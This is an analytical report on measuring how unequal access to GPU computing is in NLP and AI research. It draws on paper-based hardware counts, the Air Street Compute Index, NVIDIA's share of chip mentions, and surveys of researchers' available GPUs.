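Authors often know more about their computing than they report. Those surveyed by Hao and colleagues could estimate the running time for 281 of 312 papers. A total is harder to report because it includes failed and preliminary runs. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) gives GPU types, recorded GPU-hours and API costs, which is more than most papers do, but it leaves the further preliminary experiments it acknowledges out of its total. Strubell and colleagues' sentence-structure project consisted mostly of such trial runs, so a total that excluded them could have left out most of its computing.

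How unequal consumption is, compared with capacity, depends on how long different teams run their machines. If C is a team's capacity and T is the time it uses that capacity, consumption is proportional to C × T, ignoring differences in efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the spread of consumption across teams is:

Var(log CT) = Var(log C) + Var(log T) + 2 Cov(log C, log T)

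"Var" (variance) measures how much a quantity varies between teams. "Cov" (covariance) is positive if teams with more hardware also run it longer, and negative if they run it for less time. If hardware and time are unrelated, the covariance term is zero and consumption varies more than capacity. Hardware mentions then understate the inequality in consumption, and they understate it further if large teams also run longer experiments.

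Consumption varies less than capacity only if poorly equipped teams run their machines much longer, which they can do to some extent. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters takes 72 days on one A100 or nine days on eight. Both come to 72 GPU-days, so a lab with an eighth of the capacity would consume just as much. Access may still be unequal, because the smaller lab would wait two months longer for the result and could try fewer ideas before the next conference deadline.

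### Computing behind an API

Chen and colleagues call the computing behind a paid API "externally mediated compute", and they exclude papers that rely entirely on it from their capacity analysis. Papers that combine an API with local hardware stay in, which makes them potentially more misleading. For example, a team might send a million questions to a commercial model and analyse the answers on one desktop GPU. If the paper names that GPU, it enters the data as a small project, though most of the computing happened in the provider's data centre.

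Hardware mentions could leave out much of the compute used in recent work. Hao and colleagues classified 48.7% of their foundation-model papers as mainly about inference and 13.3% as mainly about pretraining. Inference is the stage where an API can most easily replace a researcher's own GPUs. Not all these papers used an API, since the most common models in the collection were Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and run themselves, though OpenAI's GPT models were also common.

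Leaving out papers that used only an API can make concentration look too high or too low, depending on what is being measured. If the measure is hardware ownership, these papers should arguably count as having zero GPUs. Adding ten of them to the 20 papers in the earlier example would raise the top fifth's share of GPUs from 72% to 79%. A few companies own the machines behind the APIs, so including those machines would raise concentration much further.

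If APIs mostly help groups with little hardware, GPU mentions exaggerate the differences between labs in access to computing power. But well-funded groups can also afford more API calls on top of their own machines, so mentions could instead understate those differences.

Spending would be a better basis for comparison than chips. Some papers, such as *Causal Edit Serialization*, already report it, and Hao and colleagues asked for API costs in their survey. A dollar figure lets readers compare researchers who use APIs with those who rent GPUs. But prices change, providers may give researchers free credits, and a bill does not show how much hardware the provider used or whether the researcher could have done the same work without the provider's permission.

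### Work that never reaches the NLP conferences

Much influential research on language models appears at general machine-learning conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) lists GPT-3 and the Chinchilla study of how best to scale up training among the landmark papers at NeurIPS. LoRA, a widely used method for fine-tuning models with fewer computing resources, appeared at ICLR. None of these papers is in Chen and colleagues' collection.

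NLP researchers have shifted substantially toward publishing at general machine-learning venues. Jurgens gathered about 142,000 papers from 23 conferences and journals between 2010 and 2026, and used a language model to identify the 63,000 on NLP topics. Established NLP researchers, of whom there were 4,181, published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning venues in 2015 and 31% in 2025. Their share at NLP venues stayed around 76–80% until 2020, then fell to 63% by 2025. Among new researchers with at least three first-author NLP papers, 5% of those who started in 2019 published mostly at general machine-learning venues, compared with 21% of those who started in 2024.

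Faster growth at the machine-learning conferences does not fully explain this. Jurgens also compared each established researcher's papers from 2015–2020 with their papers from 2021–2026. The share at general machine-learning venues rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The share in the main programmes of NLP conferences fell by 19.2 points, while the share in Findings, which did not exist before 2020, rose by 14.8. A collection of main-conference NLP papers therefore covers a shrinking share of what these researchers publish.

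If mostly large projects leave for other conferences, the remaining papers will make hardware look more evenly spread than it is across the field. GPT-3 and Chinchilla fit that pattern, but LoRA shows that methods needing less computing leave too. Jurgens did not measure computing, so the direction of the bias is plausible but not established. Hao and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML asked authors about computing, while ICLR did not require this information, so adding these conferences to the collection would bring in more of the largest projects but with uneven disclosure.

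Some work never appears at a conference. The professors Gil and Jha describe use company hardware for research they cannot publish, and their university papers may show only a modest cluster. The largest AI developers also do work that does not appear at conferences. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have public ties to several chip suppliers, but neither discloses which chips trained which model. Leaving out organisations like these almost certainly makes computing power look less concentrated than it is, because they are among its largest users.

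Developers who release a model don't always disclose the hardware used to train it. Ríos and colleagues audited the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as of early May 2026. A program searched each model's description page, code and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training, and found none for more than 40% of the models. As a comparison for closed models, they cite Epoch AI's database of notable models, which records training hardware for only 38% of them.

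The audit probably counts some models as disclosed whose developers never stated the training hardware. Indirect clues count as disclosure, such as a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, but a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. The audit can also miss disclosures, since some Chinese developers give the information only in Chinese-language announcements. Most of the clues indicate the manufacturer but not the number of chips, so they are more useful for estimating NVIDIA's share of the hardware than for measuring how much any developer has.

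## Why most papers name NVIDIA chips

The manufacturer is the easiest detail to identify when a paper mentions its hardware, and it is nearly always NVIDIA. That shows concentration among suppliers, which can exist without concentration among users, and vice versa. If 100 labs each owned eight NVIDIA GPUs, one company would have sold every chip, but no lab would have more GPUs than another. If ten manufacturers instead sold equal amounts and one lab bought 90% of the chips, no supplier would dominate, but the other 99 labs would share the remaining 10%.

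NVIDIA's share of mentions is not evidence for or against the claim that access to compute is concentrated, because that claim is about who uses the chips. The share still matters because when almost every lab depends on one company, a shortage or price rise affects all of them at once, and a lab with different hardware may struggle to run other people's code.

### The Compute Index

The most widely known count of chip mentions is the State of AI Report Compute Index, published by Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm. Its data come from Zeta Alpha, a search company that counts the openly available AI papers naming particular chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the mid-2026 edition, projects 49,339 chip mentions for the full year, of which 44,715 (91%) are of NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's share peaked at 94% in 2023, according to Air Street Press' *State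 of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025). The table combines these editions with the final 2024 counts in Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*.

| Manufacturer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 44,389 | about 40,300 | 44,715 |
| Apple | 604 | 741 | 998 |
| AMD | 264 | 251 | 472 |
| Huawei | 87 | 137 | 213 |
| All tracked chips | about 49,000 | about 44,600 | 49,339 |

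The 2025 figures for NVIDIA and for all chips were calculated from the growth rates Air Street gives for 2026. Huawei's 2024 figure was calculated by subtracting AMD's and Apple's figures from a combined total for the three companies.

The 2026 column is a projection from papers counted up to 1 June. A year earlier, the same method projected 43,300 mentions for 2025, about 3% too few. The live charts on the website of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report Compute Index* (2026) now include papers up to 1 September 2026, so the projection may have changed slightly.

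NVIDIA's decline from 94% to 91% may not be real. Air Street reported that mentions of Google's TPUs grew by almost 1,000% in 2024, to 1,702, which implies about 160 the year before. If TPU mentions had grown by 58%, like the total, NVIDIA's share for 2024 would still have been about 94%. TPUs had been available to outside researchers for years, so an elevenfold jump in one year could easily have come from a change in how Zeta Alpha searched for them.

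The counts are uncertain in other ways. Air Street's chart notes describe them as numbers of papers, but its commentary calls them "chip-citation counts", so a paper that names both an A100 and an RTX 4090 may count twice. If so, the 44,715 mentions come from fewer papers. The list of NVIDIA chips behind the 2024 count leaves out the A6000, one of the three GPUs that academics most often reported having in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. The chart notes also don't include error rates like those Chen and colleagues calculated for their extraction. NVIDIA would probably still rank first, since its nearest rival has a few per cent of the mentions, but a change of one or two percentage points in NVIDIA's share means little.

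Air Street also has a stake in the industry it measures. According to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* (2026), the firm invests in AI companies, including makers of developer tools and infrastructure. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 report, Nathan Benaich, the investor who led that report, acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. These interests are more of a reason to be cautious about the commentary than about the counts. At least for NVIDIA chips, Chen and colleagues found a similar succession of chips in papers they collected independently.

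### One GPU counts as much as a thousand

Each paper that names a chip adds one to that chip's count, no matter how many of the chips its authors used. If nine papers each use a single RTX 4090 and a tenth uses 1,000 H100s, the RTX 4090 accounts for 90% of the mentions but 0.9% of the GPUs.

Papers that name NVIDIA chips can come from clusters of very different sizes. Air Street Capital's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) lists the sizes of clusters, which the firm tracks separately from papers. Gadi, an Australian national supercomputer, has 16 A100s, while xAI's Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs of the H100 generation. One paper from each would add the same amount to NVIDIA's paper total.

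The two halves of the index rank the A100 and H100 in opposite orders. In mid-2026 Air Street had tracked 460,904 working GPUs of the H100 generation, 11 times its total of 41,208 for the A100. Papers, however, name the A100 about one and a half times as often as the H100 and its close relative the H200. The cluster list is incomplete, because cloud companies rarely disclose how many chips they rent out and many A100s are in university machines too small to be listed. But the list mostly reflects the hardware of a few rich companies, while the count of papers mostly reflects what ordinary researchers have. The index is therefore quite good for finding out which chips are in common use, but nearly useless for measuring how much computing anyone has.

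### Chips reach papers years after they ship

Epoch AI dates the first A100 shipments to June 2020 and the first H100 shipments to late 2022. In the NLP papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the older V100 was still the most common chip in 2022. The A100 became the most common in 2023, about three years after its release. The H100 only began to appear in 2024 and had still not overtaken the A100 by 2025.

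The Compute Index, which covers AI papers of every kind, shows the same delay:

| Chip | Mentions in 2025 | Mentions in 2026, projected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 15,300 | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| H100 and H200 | about 4,700 | 9,823 | +111% |
| RTX 4090 | about 6,000 | 6,557 | +9% |
| Blackwell (B100, B200, B300) | about 200 | 902 | 4.5 times |

The gap between sales and mentions in papers is widest for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), one Blackwell model, the B300, brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue, and the H100 less than a tenth. Yet Blackwell accounts for only 2% of the NVIDIA mentions projected for 2026. The count may miss some mentions, because Zeta Alpha tracks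 the generation under the names B100, B200 and B300, but most Blackwell chips ship inside combined units called GB200 and GB300. The chart notes do not specify whether those names count.

Part of the delay is the time research takes. Air Street expected projects that began on H100 and H200 clusters in late 2024 to appear in print in the second half of 2025. That explains about a year of the H100's delay, but not all of it.

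The RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale in October 2022, at almost the same time as the H100. Results from either chip take about as long to write up, but in 2025 the RTX 4090 still had more mentions than the H100 and H200 together. Anyone could buy the gaming card in a shop and put it in a desktop computer, whereas the H100 went mainly into data centres and cost many times as much. Apart from write-up time, the delay before a new chip appears in papers therefore probably depends on how soon ordinary researchers can get it. Some researchers may also prefer the gaming card, since many experiments fit on one and gain little from a better chip.

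Consumer cards are common in AI research as a whole, and the RTX 4090 alone accounts for about one in seven NVIDIA mentions. The card is less common in NLP. Air Street classified 6,356 papers from early 2025 by topic and found that papers on large language models were among the least likely to name the RTX 4090, which was most popular in work on 3D models. Language-model papers tended to name data-centre chips, including the H100 and H200.

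Papers also keep naming old chips for years after their release. Mentions of the V100, released in 2017, peaked only in 2023, and those of the RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card, peaked in 2024. Both are now falling by a quarter to a third each year. A count of mentions therefore reflects hardware that the industry's biggest buyers have already replaced, and it tends to miss the advantage of whoever has the newest chips.

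### What the fall in TPU mentions hides

Mentions of TPUs in papers are on course to fall by 7% in 2026, but that doesn't mean Google's chips are losing ground. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, as Peake points out in *AI Chip Architectures*, and Anthropic has contracted for TPUs that will draw about 5 gigawatts of power.

The contradiction is explained by who uses TPUs and what they publish. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership attribute TPUs to Google, and Ríos and colleagues found in their audit of Hugging Face that few other developers had trained models on them. A chip used mainly inside one company appears in papers only when that company publishes and names it, and Air Street notes that the largest developers now publish less of their best work. TPU mentions could therefore fall because outside researchers use TPUs less or because Google's researchers publish less, and we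 can't tell which from the count.

NVIDIA's lead is much smaller in computing power than in papers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* puts NVIDIA at just over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Its share may become smaller still among the largest developers. NVIDIA chips make up about 35% of the gigawatts OpenAI has arranged and about 10% of Anthropic's, based on adding up the contracts Air Street Capital lists as of October 2026. These percentages are rough because the contract figures are mostly upper limits for hardware not yet running, and deals with no disclosed power figure are left out. Even so, the organisations with the most computing power buy from several suppliers, unlike researchers who publish, who depend almost entirely on NVIDIA.

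### Why NVIDIA remains the default

The usual explanation is NVIDIA's software. CUDA, which NVIDIA released in 2007, lets programmers use a graphics chip for general calculation. In 2012 a Toronto group used it to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom, on two NVIDIA gaming cards. Most NLP researchers today work in a framework such as PyTorch and never write CUDA themselves. The framework passes each operation to a library of routines tuned for the chip. PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips, so a standard model may need few changes to run on them.

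Code that bypasses the standard routines can be tied to one company's chips. FlashAttention, a much faster way to do a transformer's central calculation, came out in 2022 as code for NVIDIA GPUs, and versions for other chips followed. Until then, a lab with other hardware had to write its own version or do without.

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured part of the difficulty of switching hardware by testing functions from three popular frameworks on GPUs and TPUs. It found that a framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to other hardware, and that some functions that still worked ran far more slowly. This is evidence that switching is difficult, but it is three years old, and the results for TPUs may not hold for AMD's chips, whose design is much closer to NVIDIA's.

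Inherited code could make NVIDIA chips a lasting default. Researchers who run a baseline often use other people's released code. If that code was written and tested on an A100, using an A100 avoids bugs and reviewers' questions about whether the comparison is fair. The researchers then release their own code, also tested on an A100. This explanation is plausible and fits the index, but the counts would look much the same if researchers chose afresh every year and NVIDIA simply had the best chips.

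NVIDIA chips would also dominate the papers if researchers had little choice. Epoch AI, relying mainly on estimates for 2024, attributes most sales of AMD's data-centre GPUs to Meta and Microsoft, and it assigns Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. Researchers outside Google mostly have to rent TPUs through its cloud. A typical university lab may never have had a serious alternative to try, whatever its members thought of CUDA. To separate the effect of software from that of supply, one would have to see which chips researchers use when they have both NVIDIA chips and an alternative available, for example on a national supercomputer.

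Gifts may also play a part. NVIDIA has long given GPUs to university labs, and for years papers commonly ended with thanks for a donated Titan card. It now runs an academic grant programme that awards hardware or computing time to selected projects. A donated card leads directly to mentions, and perhaps to more later, once students have learned to program it. There is some evidence that funding influences which chips appear in papers. In 2025, Air Street noticed that a chip from Intel's Habana kept appearing in academic projects funded by Amazon's cloud business. But those projects produced few mentions, and Habana's total is projected to fall to 24 in 2026. Google also gives researchers free TPU time, yet TPUs remain uncommon in papers. Measuring the effect of NVIDIA's grants would require comparing labs that won one with similar labs that applied and lost.

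Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued more broadly in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if a rival idea is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but these did poorly on the processors of the time. They prevailed only after people began to run them on graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker worried that as chips became more specialised, it would become more expensive to try ideas that don't fit them, such as capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design that ran badly on standard hardware.

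The argument rests on historical cases, and no one can test what would have happened if researchers in the 1990s had had better chips. Hardware and research also influence each other. NVIDIA added tensor cores to its chips after neural networks had succeeded, so the good fit between transformers and today's GPUs is partly deliberate.

The hardware lottery can help explain why the field settled on ideas that rely on multiplying tables of numbers. It doesn't explain why NVIDIA's chips do most of this arithmetic, since TPUs and most other AI chips are also built for it. NVIDIA's share must have another explanation, such as CUDA, supply or quality.

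### AMD, Apple and Huawei

On Air Street's projection for 2026, mentions of AMD chips rise by 88%, Huawei's by 56% and Apple's by 35%, which suggests that researchers are not completely locked in to NVIDIA. Apple now has more mentions than any manufacturer except NVIDIA and Google. Air Street attributes this to people running finished models on their own Macs, which complements an NVIDIA cluster more than it replaces one. AMD's growth is more relevant to NLP, because in the 2025 topic analysis the share of papers on large language models was 43 percentage points higher among those naming AMD's MI300 than in the whole collection. This difference may rest on a small number of papers, since the analysis included any pairing of chip and topic with at least three.

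Mentions of start-ups' chips are weaker evidence of independent demand, because many of the papers that name them have authors from the chip's maker. Among start-ups, Groq has the most mentions, at 264, and NVIDIA acquired it in December 2025.

NVIDIA's three larger rivals all start from a very low base. In the 2026 projection, they gain about 550 mentions combined, while NVIDIA gains roughly 4,400, and they account for 3.4% of the total. NVIDIA's share changes by less than a percentage point from the year before.

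The AMD figure is also especially uncertain, because small counts are much harder to project than large ones. In mid-2025, Air Street likewise expected AMD's mentions to almost double from 264, but the final count for that year was 251.

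## How unevenly GPUs are spread across papers and researchers

The claim that access to computing power is concentrated means that some labs buy far more GPUs than others, though nearly all buy them from NVIDIA. Researchers have measured this difference by adding up the hardware that papers report and by asking people how many GPUs they can use. On both measures, a small minority has most of the total, while the typical paper or person has around four GPUs.

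### The share held by the top fifth

Chen and colleagues rank each year's papers by reported capacity, take the top 20% and divide that group's capacity by the total:

top share = capacity of the top 20% of papers / capacity of all papers

If every paper had the same GPU capacity, the top 20% would account for 20% of the total. Papers are ranked within each year, since newer chips alone would otherwise put many 2023 papers at the top.

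In a hypothetical set of ten papers that all use A100s, nine use 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8 and 8 GPUs. The table shows how the top two papers' share of the GPUs depends on how many the tenth paper uses.

| GPUs in the tenth paper | All GPUs | GPUs in the top two papers | Top share | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47 | 24 | 51% | 3 |
| 64 | 95 | 72 | 76% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,031 | 1,008 | 98% | 3 |

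The top share can approach 100% while the other nine papers' GPU counts stay the same. It measures how many GPUs the top has relative to the rest, so a high value doesn't show whether the rest are well or badly equipped.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of NLP papers by reported GPU capacity accounted for between 83.9% and 89.9% of the total. The average paper in that fifth reported 21 to 36 times as much capacity as the average paper below it. Chen and colleagues stop at 2023 because they compare these shares with citations, which take years to build up, so the figures don't show whether the arrival of the H100 changed the concentration.

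The shares may be a little too high if the calculation includes papers recorded as having one GPU because they gave no number.

### A few very large papers

Most of the concentration probably comes from a small group of papers within the top fifth. Across all six years, the paper at the 95th percentile reported 6,048 TFLOP/s, about as much as 19 A100s. Chen and colleagues give the median as 624 TFLOP/s in one place and 455 in another, so the 95th percentile is roughly 10 to 13 times the median. But the average for the top fifth was at least 21 times the average for the rest. To pull the average up that far, a few papers must have reported far more compute than the one at the 95th percentile. The comparison is rough because the percentiles cover six years and the shares only four.

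The papers on foundation models collected by Hao and colleagues show how far a single entry can pull a total. The median was 4 GPUs, but the mean was 46.42 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 932.74. The last two numbers are enough to work out a minimum for the largest entry. The average of the squared counts equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean, and it cannot exceed the mean times the largest count. So:

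largest count ≥ (932.74² + 46.42²) / 46.42 ≈ 18,800

At least one paper in the data therefore has a recorded count of about 18,800 GPUs or more. The study gives two different figures for how many papers reported a count. This entry makes up at least a quarter of all the GPUs in the sample under one figure and more than a third under the other.

The entry could be a real training run at a large company or a mistake, for example if GPT-4o mini read a number of GPU-hours as a number of GPUs. The median would still be four without it. Medians are much more reliable than totals or top shares in data extracted by a language model, because one misread number can add thousands of GPUs to a total but barely changes the median.

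### Growth in the typical paper

The median paper's GPU capacity rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 TFLOP/s in 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. The 2025 figure equals the peak throughput of four A100s.

Newer chips account for much of this fourteenfold rise. Replacing four V100s with four A100s raises a lab's total from 448 to 1,248 TFLOP/s. The number of GPUs per paper grew much less. Among papers that gave a GPU count, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. In 2025, just over half used three to eight, and only 11.7% used nine or more. Few papers in any year used more than 32.

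The starting figure of 91 is oddly low. It is below the peak of a single V100, the most common chip at the time, even though half the papers that reported a GPU count used at least three. Many authors may have used older cards without tensor cores, which have a far lower peak in the format the method uses. If the median also includes papers that gave no count and were assigned one GPU, the true growth was smaller, because such papers were far more common in 2020.

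GPU memory grew more slowly than GPU speed. For each paper, Chen and colleagues recorded the largest memory of any GPU named in it. The median rose from about 16 GB in 2020 and 2021 to nearly 48 GB in 2025. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB just to run, so the typical GPU went from barely fitting such a model to having room for some kinds of further training.

Papers in Findings, the companion publication, use less hardware than those in the main programme. Over the six years, their median was two GPUs rather than four, and their median capacity was 360 TFLOP/s rather than 455.

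The median can rise while concentration stays the same, as it would if every paper's capacity had grown fourteenfold. The typical paper has also fallen much further behind the largest models, most of which never appear in these proceedings. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, an article for a US association of computing researchers, put the doubling time of the computing used to train notable AI models at roughly five months. At that rate, it would have doubled twelve times from 2020 to 2025, an increase of about 4,000-fold. That figure covers whole training runs, while the fourteenfold figure covers the peak speed of a set of machines, but this difference can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

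### What 229 researchers said they could use

The most detailed count of GPUs per person comes from the survey that Lee and colleagues ran for 17 days in July 2021. They asked for a rough estimate of the average number of GPUs, or equivalent accelerators, available to the respondent. Heads of labs were to give the number available to each researcher in the group. Of the 312 people who took part, 229 answered this question, and together they reported about 11,200 GPUs. The published percentages imply the following breakdown:

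| Group | People | Share of all GPUs | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 GPUs each | 15 | 85.6% | about 640 |
| Next largest | 13 | 4.7% | about 40 |
| Everyone else | 201 | 9.7% | about 5 |

The 201 people in the last row made up 87.8% of respondents. The top fifth held at least 91% of the GPUs, a slightly higher share than in the conference papers. One person reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total.

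This result also depends on very few people. Without the 15 respondents who had the most GPUs, the top 6% would be the next 13 people, and they would hold about a third of the remaining GPUs, compared with 85.6% in the full sample. Access among the other 214 respondents was therefore still uneven, but the differences were fairly ordinary. Lee and colleagues found very large values within every group they compared, so the divide is not simply between companies and universities.

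In the survey, 57.4% of respondents said a lack of computing had kept them from running important experiments, 36.2% said it had not, and the rest were unsure. For the same reason, 34.3% often or always failed to reproduce earlier results, and 41.4% sometimes did.

The number of GPUs didn't fully determine which researchers had trouble running their experiments. Those at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but seemed to have the least trouble, perhaps because they needed less compute. Four GPUs can be enough for a team that adapts small models, while 64 may be too few to train a large one.

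Participation was voluntary, and Lee and colleagues recruited respondents by emailing the ACL's members and sharing the survey on Twitter. People who had just missed a deadline for lack of GPUs had more reason to reply than people with no complaint, which would raise the 57.4%. The effect on the top share is harder to guess, because it depends on whether a handful of people with hundreds or thousands of GPUs took part. Lee and colleagues also told respondents to skip the question about GPU numbers if they could not quantify their resources. That probably removed some users of large shared clusters and cloud services, for whom no single number is right.

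Usage data from Zindi, a network of 11,000 African data scientists, give some idea of what the survey missed by having no respondents from Africa. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) estimates in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* that 5% of Zindi's members have access to computing power for research and innovation. This includes 1% who have GPUs at work and 4% whose access is more limited. Zindi's members are data scientists of many kinds, and few would publish at an NLP conference, so these figures can't be added to the survey's. But they suggest that a worldwide count of people who want to use GPUs would include many who have none, whom the published shares leave out.

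### Four GPUs for a few days

Access to GPUs depends on both how many a researcher can use and for how long. Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers about both in April 2024. The respondents came from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Even after careful tuning, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model takes 18 days on four A100s, longer than most of these researchers could keep them.

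In the same survey, 66% of researchers rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three or below on a five-point scale. Several complained about waits, which one put at up to two or three days and another said were much longer before deadlines. Few could rent GPUs instead, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip.

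At one extreme, a professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. At the other, a respondent in Switzerland expected a national programme to provide 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. Khandelwal and colleagues did not add up everyone's GPUs, and the share held by the best-equipped respondents would have meant little in such a small sample. The survey is better evidence about the middle of the range, where one unusual answer has little effect.

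The 2024 survey is still the standard source on academic access to GPUs. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still cited its findings about four GPUs and about the 85% of respondents who had no cloud budget. The newer survey by Hao and colleagues covered the GPUs that authors had used for particular papers on foundation models, which may be fewer than they could have used. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and around half used one to four, with little change from year to year.

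The typical number of GPUs has changed little. In 2021, the 201 less-equipped respondents had about five each. Academics in 2024 had four, and the median NLP paper that reported a GPU count also used four. A researcher with four GPUs today has much faster chips than in 2021, but models are also much larger.

### Whose GPUs are they?

Many researchers share GPUs, which makes access hard to measure. According to Gil and Jha, shared campus resources typically have a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Users get an allowance of credits or hours, submit jobs to a queue and often wait a long time.

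Suppose 50 researchers share a cluster of 200 GPUs, and nobody may use more than 16 at once. A member asked how many GPUs are available could truthfully answer 200 (the whole cluster), 16 (the limit) or 4 (an equal share). If all 50 answered 200, their answers would add up to 10,000 GPUs. Lee and colleagues asked for an average, which suggests the lowest answer, but they explicitly told only lab heads to give a figure per researcher. The person who reported 3,000 GPUs may have been describing a cluster used by an entire research division. If so, the survey overstates how much hardware belongs to individuals, and some of the 85.6% is shared by larger groups.

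A student's access to GPUs can also change within months. Gil and Jha note that some students can use a company's internal clusters during an internship, with anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. A student who reports having four GPUs in May could therefore report thousands in July.

National machines spread access more widely, though not evenly. According to Allen and Taufer, America's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of shared national resources from 2014 to 2023 and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These shares imply that a user at one of these universities got, on average, only about 1.2 times as much time as a user elsewhere, so most of the imbalance came from the number of users rather than the time each one got.

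Public computing capacity is growing, but so is demand for it. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Britain has committed to expanding its AI Research Resource, a group of shared supercomputers, to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes academics turning to the private sector as machine-learning research drives up computing needs. Users may be no better off with a larger machine if the queue for it is also longer, so the total number of installed GPUs is a poor guide to what each of them can run.

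### Papers are not people

The four main studies count different things:

| Study | Unit | What it counts | Typical value | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | NLP paper, 2020–2025 | Largest set-up reported | 4 GPUs | Top 20% held 84–90% of capacity, 2020–2023 |
| Hao and colleagues | Foundation-model paper, 2022–2024 | GPUs reported | 4 GPUs | Mean more than 11 times the median |
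| Lee and colleagues | Person, 2021 | GPUs available | 62% had fewer than 8 | Top 6.6% held 85.6% of GPUs |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Person, 2024 | GPUs available for one experiment, and for how long | 4 GPUs for days | Not calculated |

A few papers could account for most of the GPUs reported even if every lab had the same number. Suppose ten labs have 64 GPUs each, and each lab publishes ten papers, one using all 64 GPUs and the other nine using two each. The top 20 of the 100 papers then account for 660 of the 820 GPUs reported, or 80%. That is close to what Chen and colleagues found, but any two labs in this example have only 20% of the hardware.

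That objection doesn't apply to the 2021 survey, which counted people and asked what GPUs they had, regardless of what they published. Shared clusters are a problem for the survey, but much less so for papers, which report the GPUs used for the work. Despite their different weaknesses, both kinds of data show a few users with far more GPUs than everyone else. A very unequal distribution is therefore very likely, though the exact percentages are not very reliable.

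Counting the GPUs named in papers can also understate inequality between researchers. A researcher with 3,000 GPUs who uses eight for a paper looks the same as one who has only eight. The survey also counted GPUs without regard to speed. If the people with the most GPUs also had the newest ones, which seems likely, computing power was spread even more unevenly than GPUs were.

### Talent and data as tighter constraints

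A researcher with a tiny share of the world's GPUs may still be held back mainly by something else. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested this in *Resource Democratization* by surveying AI researchers in the United States, most of whom replied in June 2022. They found respondents among authors at 20 leading AI journals and conferences and among people in technical AI jobs on LinkedIn. They received 410 complete and 123 partial replies, and 143 respondents worked on NLP.

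| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people would deny that skill mattered to their best work, and a project abandoned for lack of GPUs could not become anyone's most significant one. The budget question is better because it forced respondents to choose. But doubling the budget of a project with four GPUs might at most pay for four more, which would not make a new kind of research possible, while hiring a good colleague might.

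Respondents also reported that, over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of computing power. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough computing power, and 57% had rejected one for this reason. Almost the same proportion of the NLP researchers in 2021 had been unable to run an important experiment, although the questions and the periods differed.

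Respondents who had used the most GPU-hours were the most concerned that a lack of computing would limit their future contributions. Gelles and colleagues suggest that this is partly self-selection, because people who choose compute-heavy topics will need more computing. Self-selection can also make the shortage look milder than it is. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a person would report few problems with computing even if they had chosen those projects because they had little of it.

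The results may also be out of date, since the survey took place five months before ChatGPT came out. At the time, 59% strongly agreed that computing power had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% expected the same of the next one. Researchers who have since watched models grow might answer differently. The response rate was also low, with replies from fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the list.

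CSET argued that if the researchers who already use the most computing are also the keenest to get more, a public programme that offers large amounts to everyone could widen the gap it was meant to close. When asked what would be useful, 325 respondents chose grant funding, which can pay for students or datasets as well as GPUs, while 268 chose government computing.

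## Which institutions and countries report the most hardware

Three studies have compared the computing power of companies and universities, and their findings seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues found that NLP papers with at least one industry author report 84.8% more computing capacity than comparable papers without one. Lee and colleagues found no evidence in their 2021 survey that industry had significantly more computing power than academia. Hao and colleagues found that GPUs were spread evenly between the two sectors in papers on foundation models, but they also describe industry as dominant at the highest levels of computing power.

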